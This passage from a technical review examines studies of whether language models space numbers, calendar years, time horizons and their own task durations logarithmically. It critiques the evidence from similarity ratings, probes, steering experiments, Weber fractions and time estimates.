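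On average across the six models, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.61), edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The separate figures add up to more than 73% because numbers close in size often share digits. When the researchers replaced logarithmic distance with the plain difference |x − y|, that difference and edit distance together explained only 57%.

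Results varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-70B, logarithmic distance explained 78% and edit distance 11%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 43% and 36%. Ratings from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also tended to fall into blocks. Edit distance produces such blocks because all numbers from 300 to 399, for example, share a first digit.

Marjieh and colleagues report that they chose the range 0 to 999 because each of these numbers is a single token in the models they tested. (Mixtral may be an exception, since Mistral-7B, from the same company, splits numbers into digits.) A model that reads 331 as one token doesn't receive its digits separately, so it must have learned from text which numbers share digits.

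### Why rating by ratio need not mean compression

The drop from 73% to 57% may not show that the models space numbers logarithmically, because the two formulas differ in more than spacing. Under the logarithmic formula, predicted similarity to 100 falls quickly and then levels off, from 0.50 for 200 to 0.25 for 400 and 0.125 for 800. Under the plain-difference formula, it falls at a constant rate. The plain difference would therefore also fit badly if a model spaced numbers evenly but gave ratings that level off. Marjieh and colleagues did not test exp(−c·|x − y|), which would be a fairer comparison because it levels off while spacing numbers evenly.

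A model could also produce these ratings without a compressed scale. Dividing the smaller number by the larger is an obvious way to get an answer between 0 and 1, and it gives exactly the logarithmic prediction. Or the model may have learned how people write about closeness. Writers treat 500 and 510 as nearly the same and describe 20 as twice as much as 10, and a model that imitates them will rate by ratio no matter how its hidden states are arranged.

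Similarity ratings provide no evidence about whether a model overestimates small quantities or underestimates large ones, because they aren't estimates. There is no true similarity between 10 and 20, so a rating can't be too high or too low. A model that rates the similarity of 500 and 510 at 0.98 may still correctly give their difference as ten.

The study also collected no ratings from people, so it can't show that digits influence models more than they influence people answering the same question. The first digit does influence people when they place numbers on a line.

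### Integers, strings and unfamiliar bases

The word "similar" does not specify how the numbers should be alike. To clarify this, the researchers wrapped each number in int() or str(), which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or a string of characters. The table gives the average share of variation that each measure explained.

| Prompt | Both measures | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone |
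|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| Marked as integers | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| Marked as strings | 62% | 41% | 31% |

The labels shifted the ratings slightly in the expected directions. Even when the prompt labeled the numbers as strings, their size predicted the ratings better than their spelling did. In a separate test with GPT-4o, asking how "close" two numbers are, instead of how similar, had much the same effect as labeling them as integers. Shared digits still raised the ratings, especially for larger numbers.

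GPT-4o and the two Llama models also rated the same numbers written in base 4 and base 8. Base 4 uses only the digits 0 to 3, and each place is worth four times the place to its right, so 999 becomes 33213. Comparing the characters is as easy as before, but working out a number's size requires an unfamiliar conversion.

In base 4, the share that logarithmic distance explained fell from 78% to 34% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 43% to 30% for GPT-4o. The share that edit distance explained rose from 11% to 37% for Llama and from 36% to 43% for GPT-4o. This suggests that the models relied more on the digits when size was hard to work out. Part of the change may come from the measure, though, because base-4 numbers have up to five digits, which allows edit distance to make finer distinctions between them.

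### Choosing a test tube

To test whether shared digits can cause mistakes, Marjieh and colleagues designed a task with a right answer. The model is given a target concentration for a compound, say 331 parts per million, and has to choose the more similar of two test tubes, one with 231 and the other with 357. The right choice is 357, which is off by 26, while 231 is off by 100. But 231 looks more like 331 because only one digit is different.

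The researchers built several thousand such problems with three-digit numbers and nearly ten thousand with five-digit ones. The lookalike was always the target with its first digit reduced by 1. The right answer kept the first digit and changed the others, so it was closer to the target by both difference and ratio. The task therefore tests whether models judge similarity by size or by shared digits, but it can't distinguish a logarithmic scale from a linear one.

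The table shows how often three of the models chose the lookalike, averaged over both orders of the options. The other three models fell between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

| Model | Three digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

Marjieh and colleagues treat these percentages as a measure of bias toward similar strings. But a model that guessed at random would choose the lookalike half the time, so Llama-3.1-8B's 47% could be mostly guessing. A useful control would be a wrong option such as 229, which is about as far from 331 as 231 is but shares no digits with 331. If the model chose 229 as often as 231, shared digits would not be the cause.

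The ratings did not predict these mistakes well. Edit distance explained much more of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings than in Llama-3.1-70B's, yet GPT-4o almost never chose the lookalike, while Llama-3.1-70B chose it in more than a tenth of the three-digit problems. GPT-4o's ratings probably reflect a broad interpretation of the word "similar" rather than difficulty judging size.

The researchers also looked for both kinds of similarity inside Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most errors. They trained one linear probe to predict the logarithmic distance between the two numbers in a prompt and another to predict their edit distance, both from the hidden state just before the model gave its rating. The first probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the true logarithmic distance, and the second's at 0.65 with the true edit distance. The second probe's predictions also correlated at 0.53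 with logarithmic distance, although the two distances themselves correlate at only 0.27. This suggests that the hidden state mixes information about the numbers' spelling and size.

### Tests on other models

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) partly replicated the rating experiment as a control for a study of calendar years. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 1525 to 2524. For most models, logarithmic distance again predicted the ratings better than edit distance.

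This confirms that size matters more than spelling, but it is weak evidence for or against compression. The largest number is only 1.66 times the smallest, and a logarithmic scale is almost linear over such a short range. Li and colleagues also did not compare logarithmic distance with the plain difference between the numbers.

Marjieh and colleagues published their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but the six models date from 2024 and none used a reasoning mode. No one seems to have published a replication on the leading models of 2026. The researchers expect that reasoning could fundamentally change the ratings. A model that works through the question first might explicitly choose a formula, such as dividing one number by the other, and its ratings would reflect that formula more than any internal scale. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on the test-tube task,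 so much stronger models are unlikely to make many.

### Similarity in place of response time

The idea of comparing models with people through the similarity of numbers is older than these ratings. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for three patterns in how quickly people pick the larger of two numbers:

- The distance effect, which Moyer and Landauer found: people are faster when the numbers are further apart.
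- The size effect: at the same distance, people are faster with smaller numbers, so 1 and 2 are easier than 8 and 9.
- The ratio effect: people get faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one grows.

Language models have no response times comparable to people's, so Shah and colleagues assumed that the more similar a model's internal representations of two numbers are, the longer the model would take to tell them apart. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two representations, each treated as a vector, without having any model compare two numbers.

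The six models included BERT and GPT-2 and had 110 to 140 million parameters, very small by later standards. The researchers gave them the numbers 1 to 9 as digits and as words. A straight line fitted the distance effect with an average R² of 0.95, and a curve fitted the ratio effect with one of 0.79. The size effect was weaker, at 0.65, and was strong only for digits (0.84).

These figures make the models look somewhat more humanlike than the evidence supports. Before fitting the distance effect, the researchers averaged all pairs at the same distance, which reduced 36 pairs to eight points and removed most of the scatter. The distance effect also doesn't require compression, because numbers on an evenly spaced line would show it too. Of the three effects, the size effect most directly distinguishes a compressed line from an evenly spaced one, and it had the weakest support.

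Shah and colleagues also arranged the numbers on a single line so that the gaps matched the dissimilarities as closely as possible. The positions correlated with the logarithms of 1 to 9 at 0.56 on average, and at 0.83 for digits in GPT-2. Even 0.83 can't establish a logarithmic scale, because evenly spaced positions would correlate with the logarithms at 0.95. Two and nine were often out of place. The researchers suggest that this is related to how people use these numbers, for instance nine in bargain prices.

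Larger versions of the same models, with about three times as many parameters, did not show stronger effects. *The Representational Geometry of Number* repeated the tests in 2026 on BERT, GPT-2 and two newer models, using the same stand-in for response time but placing the numbers in sentences. The distance and ratio effects were again nearly perfect. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the size effect appeared when the number was described as greater than another, but not when it was described as smaller.

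Cacioli's experiments on the boundaries at 10 and 100 let us check the assumption behind all of this, because his models did compare numbers. He measured how easy a comparison was by the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. When one number has more digits than the other, the two lie further apart in the hidden states than their ratio predicts. In five of the six models, these pairs also produced larger gaps than other pairs with similar ratios. This supports the assumption, though the differences were small to moderate.

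Cacioli shifted Llama-3-8B's hidden states along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the gap between the scores by 0.62 in layer 5, but by only 0.02 in layer 16, where the two groups are more clearly separated. Similarity in the middle layers may therefore be weak evidence of how easily a model can tell two numbers apart.

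## Which quantity is larger: discrimination tests

Cacioli's March 2026 study measured internal spacing and comparison in the same models, so it can show whether a compressed scale goes with human-like judgements of which quantity is larger. He registered his hypotheses before collecting data. The spacing of the hidden states tracked the ratio between quantities in every layer he analysed. The answers tracked that ratio in two of the three models, and only for numbers. The errors in those cases don't look much like human errors.

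### Numbers, durations and distances

Cacioli mainly studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. After registering the study, he added Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for some of the number experiments. Besides the 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, the materials included 19 durations from one second to a year and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 km. He put each quantity into several sentences, averaged its hidden states, and measured the distance d between every pair of averages. He then fitted three formulas to these distances:

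- Linear: d = p + q · |n₁ − n₂|
- Logarithmic: d = p + q · |ln n₁ − ln n₂|
- Power law: d = p + q · |n₁^b − n₂^b|

Here p and q are fitted constants and b is the Stevens exponent. The first two formulas are easy to tell apart with the chosen numbers, because a linear scale would put 20 of the 26 in its lowest tenth.

The logarithmic formula fitted numbers, durations and distances better than the linear one in all 16 layers analysed in each main model, which were the second half of the model. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances between numbers, compared with 14% to 32% for the linear formula. It also fitted better in all 14 layers analysed in Qwen, though the fit was looser. Durations were slightly less compressed, with a power law fitting them better than a logarithm in 9 of the 16 Llama layers.

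The base version of Llama spaced numbers just as logarithmically. The spacing therefore comes from pretraining, not from instruction tuning.

### "Three dozen" or "twenty-eight"

For the main comparison task, Cacioli wrote pairs of quantities as phrases, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and asked which was larger, A or B. The 1,500 pairs covered five starting sizes and six ratios, from 1.05 to 3. Durations and distances had 900 pairs each.

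| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, number phrases | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Weber fraction | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 95% interval | 0.04 to 0.36 | not given | 0.04 to 1.53 |
| Better predictor of accuracy | ratio | difference | ratio |
| Accuracy, durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | not tested |
| Accuracy, distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | not tested |

Cacioli puts the human Weber fraction for number at 0.10 to 0.25. The estimates for Llama and Qwen fall inside that range, but their intervals are too wide to show that the models match people. Llama's interval includes values as low as 0.04 and as high as 0.36, and Qwen's extends to 1.53.

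The evidence that accuracy depends on ratio is firmer. Cacioli compared how well the ratio and the absolute difference predicted right and wrong answers. When his results are converted into likelihoods, Llama's answers are about 43 times as probable if accuracy depends on the ratio as if it depends on the difference, and Qwen's are about 190 times as probable. Mistral's answers are about 420 times as probable if accuracy depends on the difference. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence because they treat every pair as independent. Mistral's accuracy rose with the ratio in another task, where the two quantities appeared in a short passage, so its reliance on differences may be specific to the phrases.

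### Why a fraction of 0.20 can mislead

A Weber fraction summarises a whole curve of accuracy against ratio, and Llama's curve has an odd shape. Suppose that "just telling apart" means being right 75% of the time, a common convention. For an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 and constant noise on a logarithmic scale, accuracy at ratio r is

P(correct) = Φ(0.674 · ln r / ln 1.2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This observer would score 57% when the quantities differ by 5% and almost 100% when one is three times the other. Llama scored 75.2% and 89.2%. It did far better than the observer on the hardest pairs and worse on the easiest.

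Cacioli corrected the Weber fraction for the model's preference for one answer position, which may explain part of the mismatch. But a curve this flat also suggests that many errors had little to do with how close the two quantities were. A model that worked out half the pairs exactly and guessed at the rest would score 75% at every ratio. Phrases like "three dozen" prevent a direct comparison of digits, but a model can still work out their exact values, so the task partly measures how well it converts phrases into numbers.

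Weber's law also requires the fraction to stay the same at different sizes. Under Cacioli's registered criterion, a model could pass with either a constant fraction or an overall fraction within the human range. Llama met the second condition, so Cacioli did not run the planned test of constancy. A separate measure of Llama's sensitivity varied by about 29% between starting sizes, which he describes as partial constancy.

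Logarithmic spacing alone wouldn't guarantee that the smallest detectable difference is a constant fraction of the number, because Weber's law also requires the spread around every number to be the same on that scale. Cacioli found that the spread between sentences along Llama's magnitude direction shrinks as numbers grow, with an exponent of −0.19, so at 1,000 it is only about 27% as large as at 1. If this spread limited the model's judgements, Llama would detect smaller relative differences between large numbers than between small ones. Cacioli calls the pattern the opposite of human noise because he compares the exponent with 1, which is the right benchmark for a linear scale. The benchmark for a logarithmic scale is 0, so the models are closer to Weber's law than his description implies.

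### Mistral and the written digits

Mistral scored 50.0% on a control task with ordinary digits, such as 47 against 83, while Llama and Qwen scored 99.9%. Cacioli concluded that Mistral represents magnitude but cannot use it in comparisons.

Cacioli's other results contradict this. In the same study, Mistral got 99.4% of digit comparisons right with the prompts for a different experiment. In his follow-up on digit boundaries, he presented each pair in both orders to cancel position bias, and Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma all got at least 99.9% right. The prompt therefore probably caused the 50.0% score. Cacioli's original prompts, which did not label the options A and B, also produced 50% accuracy and a position bias.

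The same caution applies to the base version of Llama, which scored 50% on the number phrases. Cacioli infers that pretraining creates the spacing and instruction tuning makes it usable. But *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) found that five base models could compare quantities when they only had to complete a sentence with the larger one. The base Llama may have failed because it had never learned to follow a multiple-choice instruction.

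### Durations and distances in mixed units

The duration and distance pairs mixed units, so a model also had to convert between them. To compare 1 year with 200 days, for example, it must know how many days are in a year. The chance-level scores on these pairs, the clearest apparent gap between internal spacing and behaviour, may therefore partly reflect conversion errors.

Cacioli's own check suggests that the mix of units was a problem. The hidden states for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. In that case, the registered plan called for a test with all durations in seconds and all distances in metres. Cacioli did not run this test, arguing that the models were at chance whatever the format. But he had tried only the mixed format, so we can't tell from the results whether the models had trouble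 with units or were unable to compare durations.

Sasaki and colleagues show that models can do better than guessing when units are mixed. They asked seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to compare lengths and masses, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply as they approached equality. The two results are compatible because Sasaki's models were newer than Cacioli's and the task covered a much wider range of ratios.

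That drop near equality resembles Weber's law, but Sasaki and colleagues trace it to two cues: which number is larger, and which unit is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number favours the first length by a factor of 92 and the unit favours the second by a factor of 100. When two quantities in different units are nearly equal, the cues almost cancel, so a model that weighs them crudely will make its mistakes there. In Qwen3-4B, when the two quantities were within a factor of about 1.6, the true ratio explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while which way the two cues pointed explained 76%. Changing the parts of the hidden state that carried these cues changed the model's answers more reliably than changing the parts that carried each quantity's overall size.

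Accuracy can therefore depend on the ratio even if the model's representation of size isn't blurred. Cacioli's example of 1 year and 200 days has the same conflict, because the larger number has the smaller unit.

### Shifting the hidden states

To test whether models use the logarithmic spacing when they compare numbers, Cacioli changed their hidden states. He trained a linear probe to predict a number's logarithm from the hidden states, which gave him a direction along which numbers grow. He then pushed the states along this direction at four strengths in 200 comparison questions and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. As a control, he also pushed them in ten random directions.

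The registered version used written digits and failed its criterion. The models already answered almost every question correctly, which left little room for change. Cacioli then repeated the experiment with number phrases, as an exploratory analysis:

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Compared with random pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 | 1.2 times |
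| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.3 times |

In each model, the spacing was most clearly logarithmic in the later layer. Cacioli concludes that models use magnitude in early layers, and that the logarithmic spacing in later ones is not used in the comparison. He suggests that the later layers may instead organise magnitude for predicting further text.

The size of the effect at Llama's layer 23 is uncertain. The paper's table gives 0.001 and its text gives 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. Both figures fit the reported ratio of 1.22 if the table rounds 0.0011, so one of them probably has a misplaced decimal point. The late effect is therefore either 4% or 39% as large as the early one. Either way, the magnitude direction had little more effect than a random one, which is better evidence for Cacioli's conclusion than the drop from the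 early effect. The Mistral results support it less well, because the late effect, though tiny, was still more than twice that of random directions.

Even the early effect is small, at 2.8 percentage points. The direction is also poorly determined. Each hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and the probe had only 26 numbers to learn from, so it fitted them perfectly in every layer, as would infinitely many other directions. Cacioli checked that the main direction of spread among the numbers tracked their logarithms, with a correlation above 0.80. That makes the chosen direction reasonable but doesn't show that the model uses it to determine magnitude.

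The pushes may also have been weaker in later layers. In the follow-up, Cacioli scaled each push by the size of the probe's weights. Hidden states usually grow from layer to layer, and a probe needs smaller weights to read larger states, so this method can give the smallest push where the largest is needed. The effect of random pushes in that experiment also fell from 0.009 in layer 5 to 0.002 in layer 16. Alternatively, the model may have finished comparing the numbers by layer 23, in which case changing them has no effect, however it made the comparison.

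### An exponent of 0.01

Cacioli fitted the power law to distances between numbers and found a Stevens exponent of about 0.01 in all three models. He notes that this is stronger compression than in any human sense, the closest being brightness at 0.33, and suggests that models can compress more because they lack the brain's biological limits.

Stevens's exponents describe people's stated judgements, which depend on how they use numbers as well as on what they sense, whereas Cacioli's exponent describes distances between a model's internal states. A fair comparison would match Cacioli's exponent with distances between patterns of human brain activity, or Stevens's exponents with a model's ratings of how large quantities seem.

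The exponent is also less informative than its precision suggests. A power law with b = 0.01 is almost identical to a logarithm, so the fit shows only that the logarithm needed no correction. All three models have the same exponent, which suggests it may be the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. Cacioli acknowledges that his correlations between distance patterns can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth forms of compression. The exponent is evidence that these models compress numbers heavily, but not that they compress them more than people do.

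### Information that models don't use in their answers

Other experiments have found gaps between what models' hidden states contain and what the models answer, but did not test whether the internal scale is logarithmic. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while a linear classifier reading their hidden states at the end of the question was right 94% to 99% of the time.

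This comparison favours the classifier, which had 8,000 training examples while the models saw only one, in the prompt. Some models copied superficial features of that example. Llama-2-7B, for instance, always chose the second number when the example's answer came second, and the first when the researchers swapped the order. Fine-tuning the models on the same 8,000 examples raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so most of the gap arose because they had not learned the task.

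A similar gap appears with facts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. A model's stated lengths ranked the rivers correctly more often than its direct answers did. The direct answers depended heavily on which river the question mentioned first and also favoured the more famous one. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they relied more on their own figures.

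### Testing models that compare digits perfectly

Researchers can no longer measure a model's Weber fraction by having it compare written digits. Yuchi and colleagues report 100% accuracy when both numbers use the same notation, and without errors there is no measurable threshold. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still lists the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 as a typical failure, but that example has circulated since 2024. It also comes from reading the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, so that 11 beats 9, and not from an imprecise sense of size.

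GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, scored 94% overall when comparing numbers in mixed notation, but only about 75% to 85% when the numbers were within 7% of each other. A model that writes out the conversion can avoid such mistakes, so this task also tests calculation more than estimation of size. There appear to be no published Weber fractions for the leading models of late 2026.

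When accuracy is perfect, researchers can still use the gap between scores to measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer, as Cacioli did. This requires access to the scores, and with digits the gap partly reflects how the numbers are written. Digits alone can even produce a ratio effect. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a small model only on artificial sequences, with no human text. After 8,192 examples in its prompt, the model picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time at a ratio of 14 to 15. A model that had learned to compare only first digits would show much the same pattern, because 350 and 700 differ in the first digit while 700 and 750 don't.

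An approximate task for current models therefore has to present quantities without numerals and make them hard to count exactly. For models that accept images, the task could use pictures of many objects. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) provides a set of pictures with 12 quantities and six controlled conditions. The controls matter because the size and density of objects also affect people's judgements of number. For a discrimination test, researchers would show each pair of pictures in both orders and prevent the model from using tools or writing out a count. They would also repeat each ratio at several sizes, to check whether telling 20 dots from 25 is as hard as telling 80 from 100.

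## Years, time horizons and durations

The models Cacioli tested represented durations logarithmically but did no better than chance at comparing them. Other experiments, with calendar years, time horizons and task lengths, have had mixed results. Models rate distant years as more alike than recent ones, as compression would predict. Their hidden states place long time horizons closer together, though it is hard to show that the spacing is logarithmic. Their estimates of how long their own work takes can be several times too high, but that error looks more like confusing machine work with human work than like compression.

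### Years measured from the present

The similarity ratings that Li and colleagues collected for the numbers 1525 to 2524 were a control. In the main experiment, the same 12 models rated the same numbers as years. The researchers suspected that models measure years from the present, so that 2005 and 2015 seem further apart than 1815 and 1825. For a reference year R, their formula for the distance between years i and j is

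d = | ln|R − i| − ln|R − j| | if both years are on the same side of R,

d = ln|R − i| + ln|R − j| if they are on opposite sides.

With R = 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is ln 20 − ln 10 = 0.69, while the distance between 1815 and 1825 is 0.05.

The researchers set R to 2025 for every model because they expected a fitted value to absorb other influences on the ratings. Separately, they estimated each model's reference year from the data by finding where neighbouring years were rated least similar. The estimates were reasonably clear for only five models, and ranged from 2010 to 2024. The table shows these estimates and how much of the variation in ratings was explained by two formulas, ordinary logarithmic distance and distance from 2025.

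| Model | Estimated reference year | Years, ordinary | Years, from 2025 | Numbers, ordinary | Numbers, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2020 | 28% | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2012 | 54% | 63% | 79% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2011 | 48% | 45% | 71% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2010 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 49% |

The reference formula, which uses distance from 2025, fitted the data on years better than both ordinary logarithmic distance and edit distance in six of the 12 models, though in one of those six it explained less than 4% of the variation. Its advantage came mostly from ordinary logarithmic distance fitting years less well than it fitted the plain numbers used as a control. The reference formula itself explained more of the variation for years than for plain numbers in only three models. In GPT-4o, it fitted plain numbers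 better than years, even though plain numbers have no present date to serve as a reference point.

The formula helps to explain this. It puts 1925 and 2125 at a distance of 9.2, but 1525 and 1925, which are twice as many years apart, at only 1.6. Across all pairs in the experiment, about 94% of the variation in the formula's distances comes from whether the two years lie on the same side of 2025. A good fit is therefore mainly evidence that a model separates past from future, and only weak evidence of how it spaces the years within each. Splitting the years at 2025 also gives the same result for 95% of pairs as splitting them by first digit, which changes at 2000, so a model that grouped years by their first digit would seem to have a reference point in the present.

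The choice of 2025 for R strongly affects the distance between some pairs of years. If R were 2010, 2005 and 2015 would fall on opposite sides of it, and their distance would rise from 0.69 to 3.2. But only 15 of the 1,000 years would change sides, so the overall fit barely depends on which recent year is used as the reference. Researchers could test for compression by using only pairs of past years and comparing how well logarithmic distance from the present and even spacing fit the data.

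The comparison of neighbouring years is better evidence. In the five models with a clear result, neighbours were least alike somewhere between 2010 and 2024, not at 2000, where the first digit changes, so that digit can't be the whole explanation. The ten open models also have neurons that respond more strongly to a number when it is labelled as a year. In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective of these neurons was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further away in either direction. For past years, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of this activity in the best layer of Qwen2.5-72B.

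Li and colleagues trace the pattern partly to training text. They found a similar arrangement of years in three embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and similar uses. The embedding models placed future years especially close together, and the chat models also rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years. This is probably because people have written little that distinguishes 2310 from 2350. But embedding models are also trained networks, so these results don't establish what the text alone would produce. If the training text does explain the pattern, distant years are compressed because there is less to say about each of them, rather than because of a general tendency to compress large magnitudes.

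### From tomorrow to five hundred years

*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) studies how seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters represent time horizons, or how far ahead an event or a plan lies. It uses 500 sets of ten sentences about an awaited event, such as a family expecting a child. The sentences in each set differ only in the final phrase, which places the event a day, a week, a month or half a year ahead, or 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 or 500 years ahead.

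The researchers trained probes on other sentences to tell short horizons from long ones, which gave them a direction for time. They averaged the hidden states for each of the ten horizons, projected the averages onto that direction and compared the positions with the logarithm of the number of days. Averaged over layers, the logarithm explained from 90.5% of the variation in position (in Pythia-12B) to 95.4% (in Qwen3-14B).

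These figures rule out even spacing in days, which would put a century only a fifth of the way to 500 years and crowd the other eight horizons into the first tenth. They don't rule out a model that represents only the order of the horizons and places them at about equal intervals. Such a model would also seem to use a logarithmic scale, because the researchers chose horizons that are roughly evenly spaced on one. The ranks 1 to 10 correlate with the logarithms of the ten horizons at 0.995.

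Gupta and Shenk did test rank order as a rival. They compared the two accounts with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A line on the logarithm and a line on the rank have the same number of parameters, so the difference in their scores depends only on how far each misses the data:

ΔAIC = 10 · ln(squared error with rank / squared error with logarithm),

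where 10 is the number of horizons. The logarithm's advantage averaged between 2.6 and 4.8 points, depending on the model. That means the squared error with rank was about 30% to 60% larger. In Qwen3-14B, the logarithm left 4.6% of the variation unexplained and rank would leave about 6%.

The researchers count a difference of less than 6 points as inconclusive. They still concluded that the models encode the amount of time and not just its order, partly because the logarithm fit best in 97% of the comparisons on individual layers. But each layer modifies the previous layer's output, and all layers processed the same sentences, so these results are far from independent.

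Two curves more flexible than the logarithm fitted the data better. A pair of straight lines on the logarithmic scale, with a break between them, had an advantage of 11 to 20 AIC points, and an S-shaped curve had an advantage of 8 to 13. Both count as decisive under the same rule. Gupta and Shenk treat the two curves as refinements of the logarithm that capture a levelling off at horizons of several centuries. With only ten data points, the usual small-sample correction to AIC would reduce each advantage by about 11 points, cancelling nearly all of the S-curve's advantage and more than half of the other's.

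An S-curve could also come from the probes. They were trained to sort sentences into two groups, and one of the two sets of training sentences used "next year", "in five years", "in a decade" and "in fifty years" as examples of long horizons. This training rewards a probe for putting those phrases on the same side, but not for spacing them by length.

Choosing horizons at irregular intervals would separate the effect of a horizon's length from that of its position in the list. For example, the list could be one, two, three and four days, then one, two, three and four years, then a century. Equal steps between consecutive horizons would then differ clearly from logarithmic spacing.

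The study also suggests that internal spacing is not a reliable guide to behaviour. Before the main analysis, the models labelled sentences as short or long after seeing two worked examples. When the sentence named a time, six models got 86% to 95% right. Pythia-12B got 63%, not far above guessing, even though the logarithm explained over 90% of the variation in its positions. In every model, the attention heads (components that move information between words) that best encoded the horizon were almost entirely different from those that most affected the model's output.

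### A model's estimate of its own working time

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed the models. These estimates could be too long or too short, unlike anything in the studies of years and horizons. The tasks ranged from a "hello world" program to an engine for matching text patterns, and the frontier models took about 1 to 90 seconds.

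| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.03 |

The paper's headline figure, that models overestimate by a factor of 4 to 7, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The typical estimates from the two small open models were too short and had almost no relation to the actual times.

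A model has no clock while it writes, and the time it needs depends on hardware and network delays that the prompt doesn't mention. To estimate that time well, it would have to know how fast such systems usually run. Asking for an estimate after the task didn't help much. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds. Models do better when the length of the work is visible. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, found that six models could usually tell which of two finished responses had taken longer to generate.

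### Compression or human working times

An estimate that is six times too long could come from a compressed scale, or from a model giving the time that a person would need. The two explanations predict different slopes in the equation

ln(estimate) = a + b · ln(actual time).

If a model is wrong by the same factor on every task, b is 1 and a is the logarithm of that factor. If it compresses durations, b is below 1, so the overestimate shrinks as tasks get longer and eventually becomes an underestimate. Both can give the same ratio in the middle of the range:

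| Actual time | Estimate if b = 1 | Estimate if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 12 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 50 seconds | 300 seconds | 134 seconds |

A median ratio therefore can't distinguish them. The correlation can't either, because the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the log estimates and divided by the spread of the log times. GPT-5's correlation of 0.65 would give a slope of 0.65 if the two spreads were equal, and a slope of 1 if the log estimates were spread about 1.5 times as widely as the log times. Garikaparthi reports neither the slopes nor the spreads.

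Some of the detailed results misleadingly resemble compression. OLMo3-7B's ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 1.79 on easy tasks to 0.39 on very hard ones. But its estimates were unrelated to the actual times, and a model that answered "15 seconds" to everything would show the same decline. GPT-4o was tested on six longer tasks, in which it could run code and edit files. It overestimated two tasks that took about 10 seconds by factors of 11 and 15, and underestimated three of the other four. A line through these results would have a slope of about 0.3. However, the four long tasks all ran for 609 to 616 seconds, probably because a ten-minute limit stopped them, while GPT-4o had estimated the time needed to finish the work.

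GPT-5 completed all six of these longer tasks in 41 to 75 seconds each. Its median overestimate was a factor of about 7.5, slightly larger than on the 68 shorter tasks. Compression should have made the factor smaller on the longer tasks. The two sets of tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but the results show no sign of a slope below 1.

The better evidence against compression comes from comparisons. Garikaparthi asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer, and chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 was right on two of them (18%). Compression alone could not push a model below 50%, because a compressed scale keeps durations in order. A model that picked the task that is harder for a person would score below 50% on these pairs.

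Still, with only 11 pairs, a model that guessed would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and at least one of four guessing models would do so about 12% of the time. The other three models scored 45% to 55%. Several pairs were also nearly tied, with times such as 8.3 and 8.4 seconds. On randomly chosen pairs, where one task typically took two to four times as long as the other, accuracy was close to 100%.

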